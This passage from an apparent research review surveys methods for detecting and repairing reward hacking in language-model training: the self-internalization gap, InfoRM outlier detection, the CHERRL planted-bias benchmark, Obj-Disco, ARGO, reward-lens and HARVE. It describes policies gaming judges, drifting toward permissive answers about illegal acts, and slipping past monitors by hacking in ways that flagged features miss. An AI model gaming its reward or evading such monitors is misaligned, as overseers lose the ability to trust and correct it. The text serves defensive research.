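The method depends on reconstructing the reward accurately, and it did this least well for ArmoRM, possibly because ArmoRM's gate changes the weights from prompt to prompt, which makes the total harder to learn from behavior. The rank correlation between the reconstructed and true scores was 0.81, compared with 0.86 to 0.89 for the other four reward models. A developer who uses ArmoRM already has its 19 scores, but Beigi and colleagues report results only for the total, so we can't tell from their runs whether the labelled heads kept their meaning.

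### Warnings without readable parts

Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a warning signal that uses the text of the rubric but no verdicts. They call it the self-internalization gap. At each checkpoint, the policy sees the rubric and writes ten answers to each of 300 prompts. The researchers then calculate how probable the same policy finds those answers with and without the rubric in view:

Δ = average of [ℓ(answer | prompt) − ℓ(answer | prompt and rubric)],

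where ℓ is the average log-probability per token. If ℓ is −1.35 without the rubric and −1.20 with it, Δ is −0.15. As the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it, Δ rises towards zero. A policy that learns to mislead the judge instead may move its ordinary answers in a different direction, which would explain why the gap stops closing.

In each of the four main runs, Δ correlated with the reference panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97. Any two curves that rise and then level off will correlate strongly, so the timing of their peaks is better evidence. In every run, Δ and the panel's score peaked within 100 steps of each other. The training judge's score peaked at or next to the last checkpoint, so with the weak judge, a team watching that score would have seen no reason to stop. But 100 steps is about a fifth of a run, and a team can recognize a peak in Δ only after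 the curve starts to fall.

The gap also fails to detect problems that the rubric leaves out, because it measures how well the policy has learned the rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept narrowing until the end, so a team relying on it would have continued training. Yet the panel, judging that run without a rubric, mostly preferred the untrained model.

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, take a different signal from inside a reward model called InfoRM. InfoRM compresses each answer into a short list of numbers before scoring it. Training encourages InfoRM to retain only the information that predicts human preferences. The numbers have no names, so this bottleneck is not a concept bottleneck.

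Miao and colleagues record the mean μ and covariance Σ of these lists for the starting model's answers. They then measure how unusual a new answer's list s is with the Mahalanobis distance:

D = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)).

This distance accounts for how much each number usually varies. If one number usually varies by 1 and another, independent of it, by 0.1, a shift of 0.5 gives a distance of 0.5 in the first but 5 in the second. If the starting model's lists follow a Gaussian distribution, the squared distance D² has a known distribution, and the method can flag answers whose distance is so large that it would occur less than 1% of the time. A rising share of flagged answers during training is a warning that a team can use to decide when to stop.

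Miao and colleagues found that hacked answers were clear outliers in their reward model for four language models on 15 datasets, while other answers from the trained policies stayed close to the starting distribution. They did not see this separation in ordinary reward models. GPT-4 identified the hacked answers by looking for common patterns of hacking, so the evidence is strongest for familiar hacks. An outlier could also be an unusually good answer, and its distance from the starting distribution does not show what makes it unusual.

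### A test with planted biases

Comparing detectors is difficult because researchers rarely know when hacking began. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* solves this with CHERRL, a controlled environment that deliberately induces hacking by adding a bonus for a chosen feature to a clean judge's score. Hacking is considered to have started once the average bonus and the share of high-scoring answers with that feature have each passed a threshold. The researchers tried 12 combinations of thresholds and used the starting step that came up most often.

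The detectors received the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores from six hacked runs, but not the split between clean score and bonus. One detector was a purpose-built agent that compared early and late answers, formed a hypothesis about the shortcut, and narrowed down when it appeared. Another was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with a general instruction to look for hacking. The simplest were fixed monitors, which read three answers and the policy's reasoning at each of 16 evenly spaced steps and judged each step separately.

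| Detector | Hacked runs missed (of 6) | Total timing error on detected runs (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose-built agent with Qwen3.5-plus | 0 | 120 |
| Claude Code with Qwen3.5-plus | 0 | 198 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus | 0 | 274 |
| Fixed monitor with Qwen3.5-plus | 3 | 217 |
| Fixed monitor that also saw total scores | 3 | 300 |

Four of these detectors used the same underlying model, so how they searched seems to matter a lot. Comparing answers across training revealed shortcuts that looked harmless at any single step. Giving the fixed monitors the total score did not help them.

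Some detectors caught the hacking but misidentified its cause. In one run, the bonus rewarded particular words, and the policy began repeating "empower". Claude Code with the small Haiku model dated the change to within 34 steps but attributed it to answer length. In a run that rewarded self-praise, Claude Code with Qwen3.5-plus was 12 steps off but attributed the change to the answers' formatting. A team that acted on these reports would have stopped training at about the right time but tried to fix the wrong problem.

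The test is a limited guide to whether the detectors could give early warning. They searched complete logs after training had ended, so they could compare early answers with late ones that a live monitor would not yet have had. All six runs were hacked, so the comparison can't measure how often the detectors raise false alarms. Each run also had only one planted bias, whereas real judges have many.

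CHERRL also shows that the most useful decomposition for detecting hacking would separate the clean score from the bonus, because the researchers can see hacking begin when they plot the two separately. A rubric instead divides the reward by topic, and a judge biased toward confident or lengthy answers can add undeserved credit to every criterion at once. The curves for all the criteria would then rise together, as they would if the policy were improving.

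No detector in the comparison was given verdicts on individual criteria, so it is unclear whether those verdicts would have made warnings earlier or more reliable. CHERRL could test this directly by giving the same agent the verdicts in half of the trials. So far, there is better evidence that decomposition helps to explain and repair reward hacking than that it helps to detect it.

### Looking for hacks that nobody expected

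IR³ can only flag features that resemble its labelled hacks, and Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that this limits it against unanticipated ones. Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, try to recover a reward's parts without such a list. Their method, Obj-Disco, uses checkpoints saved during training and builds an explanation of the reward one objective at a time:

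1. From 100 random prompts, it selects the 25 on which the objectives found so far explain the reward worst.
2. A language model reads how the answers to those prompts changed over training and proposes objectives in plain language.
3. A judge model scores the answers on each proposed objective, and the method chooses the one that best explains the remaining reward.
4. The method keeps that objective if other judge models give similar scores for it and its average score follows a predictable trend.

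The result is a weighted sum, like a rubric written after the fact. Chen and colleagues checked it by training new policies on the recovered objectives. These policies earned over 90% as much of the original reward as policies trained directly on that reward.

To test whether Obj-Disco could discover misaligned objectives, the researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with an open reward model for helpfulness. In one trial, Obj-Disco recovered three objectives: clearer practical advice (weight 0.35), longer answers (0.27) and more permissiveness in discussing illegal or unethical acts (0.08). Across 34 trials, it found a misaligned objective 58.8% of the time. A language model asked to list the objectives in one step never found one. When Obj-Disco used random prompts instead of those it explained worst, its success rate fell to 32.4%, though the difference could be due to chance.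 Including intermediate checkpoints also seemed to help. Obj-Disco found a misaligned objective in three of four trials with the full sequence, but in only one of four with just the first and last checkpoints.

These results are encouraging for the hardest of the three tasks, but a single trial misses the problem about 40% of the time. If trials were independent, at least one of three would find it about 93% of the time. The prompts also came from a dataset designed to draw out harmful answers, which gave the permissive behavior many chances to appear, and it might have gone unnoticed on ordinary prompts.

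An explanation can fit the reward well overall and still leave out an objective with a weight as small as 0.08, and that objective may be the one that matters for safety. Obj-Disco reduces this risk by searching where its current explanation fails, but can't eliminate it.

A plain-language objective can also be easy to read but hard to connect to what the policy is doing. Chen and colleagues showed people example answers from different points in training and asked which of four objectives the answers illustrated. People chose correctly 39.9% of the time when Obj-Disco had selected the examples and 25.5% of the time when the examples were random, where guessing would give 25%.

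*Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes ARGO, a related method from OpenAI that starts from the reward model instead of the trained policy. ARGO uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write rubrics. A rubric earns a high reward if a judge that follows it prefers the same answers as the opaque reward model.

One of the best rubrics for a reward model trained on general users' preferences described concrete content such as code and lists as "Highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". It also listed a preference for accepting the user's premise rather than questioning it. Another reward model for web pages preferred a page with a better layout even though its buttons were broken. Nobody had to label these biases in advance, and a developer could look for them before training a policy.

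However, the best rubrics matched the general users' reward model on only about 76% of new comparisons. The mismatches could reflect further preferences that a policy might exploit. The comparisons also used existing answers, not answers written to earn a high score. Sodhi and colleagues add that it is unclear whether editing a criterion in such a rubric would change the policy as intended.

### From a contribution to a cause

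A breakdown shows how much each part adds to a score, but that can be a poor guide to what would happen if the part changed. *reward-lens* tests this inside two reward models, ArmoRM and the conventional model Skywork. Each has 64 internal components whose contributions, plus terms for the input and a constant, add up exactly to the score. The library's developer swapped each component's activations between a preferred and a rejected answer and measured the effect.

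In one comparison about helpfulness, a component in Skywork's last layer made the largest contribution, 5.6 points. But swapping a component in the first layer, which other layers depend on, had the largest effect, 30.3 points. The average rank correlation between contribution and effect was −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM. These averages come from only three answer pairs per model, so the exact figures mean little, but they are a reason not to infer causes from contributions alone.

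The problem affects any attempt to explain what in the network activated a feature. It doesn't affect the components of an ordinary weighted rubric or the final features in IR³, because these add to the reward directly, so deleting one changes the total by exactly its contribution.

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) edits the final step of a reward model, where contributions and effects are the same. The paper introduces a benchmark of 1,203 pairs, each with a good answer and a hacked one, covering 13 kinds of hacking, such as removing necessary caveats from legal advice. Eight open reward models scored the good answer higher in 68% to 84% of pairs on average, but one of them did so in only 21% of the pairs with missing caveats.

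For each kind of hacking they want to correct, they take the pairs that fool the reward model and average the difference between the hacked and good answers' activations. If P projects activations onto the resulting directions and w is the list of weights that produces the final score, the edited weights are

w_new = w − α · P · w.

With α = 1, those directions no longer affect the reward. If the original weight along one direction is 0.5, α = 1.25 changes it to −0.125, so the reward model penalizes what it used to reward. The best α was above 1 for all eight reward models. The edit raised accuracy on new examples of the corrected kinds by an average of 21.1 percentage points. Accuracy on the other kinds changed little in most models.

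These tests use fixed pairs, so they don't show what a policy would learn from the edited reward. The edit removes at most four directions from activations that can have thousands of dimensions, and a policy could still find another way to earn an undeserved score. The *reward-lens* documentation lists as an open question whether such edits transfer to a later training run.

### Repair and renewed training

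Beigi and colleagues continued training after diagnosis, which makes *IR³* one of the few tests of a full repair. They started from the hacked policies and tried four methods. The first trained the policy on the reconstructed reward without the flagged features. The second also penalized those features, and the third capped how much reward they could contribute. The fourth sampled 16 answers per prompt from the hacked policy, chose the one with the best score after the penalty, and trained the policy to imitate it.

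The table compares these repairs with two alternatives. Each column covers a different kind of hacking. The gap is the difference between proxy and gold reward on the synthetic task, and the win rate compares answers of equal length.

| Method | Gap | Win rate (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacked policy | 1.86 | 50.0 | 23.4 |
| KL penalty | 1.42 | 54.8 | 18.2 |
| InfoRM | 1.08 | | 14.5 |
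| Flagged features removed | 0.62 | 63.5 | 10.8 |
| Flagged features penalized | 0.41 | 67.2 | 8.2 |
| Ceiling on flagged features | 0.45 | 68.5 | 8.8 |
| Imitation of the best answers | 0.71 | 71.8 | 11.5 |

All four repairs did better than the KL penalty and InfoRM, which don't use information about which features caused the problem. This is good evidence that locating a hack can lead to a better repair. Penalizing the features worked better than removing them, which fits the *HARVE* result that the best edits went past zero. Penalizing them also kept the refusal rate for harmful requests slightly above its original level (91.2% vs. 89.8%).

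However, the repair gives the policy a new reward to exploit, and Beigi and colleagues did not report running the diagnosis again on the repaired policies. Their measures of length and refusal track the hacks the repair targeted, so these measures would miss most new ones. The gold reward on the synthetic task is a broader check, and it rose from 3.52 to 4.38 with the penalty. Any new hack in that run therefore lowered the gold reward by less than the repair raised it.

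The flagged features are also less useful as a monitor once they are part of the reward. A policy can lower their activation either by no longer hacking or by hacking in a way the features don't detect. A team that uses IR³ for repair would therefore need new labelled examples or an independent judge to check the result.

Chen and colleagues come closer to a full cycle of diagnosing a problem, fixing it and checking again. In one trial, Obj-Disco had found an objective that rewarded more detailed descriptions of illegal activities. The researchers replaced it with one that discouraged help with illegal or harmful acts, trained the model on the revised objectives, and ran Obj-Disco ten more times. None of these trials found a misaligned objective. If each trial still had an independent 58.8% chance of finding the old problem, the probability that all ten would miss it is about 1 in 7,000.

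That is strong evidence that the repair removed the original problem, but weaker evidence that nothing replaced it, because the same tool may be worse at finding a different hack. The crystal generator's third exploit, for example, existed only because of the researchers' second repair, so no search of the original reward could have found it.
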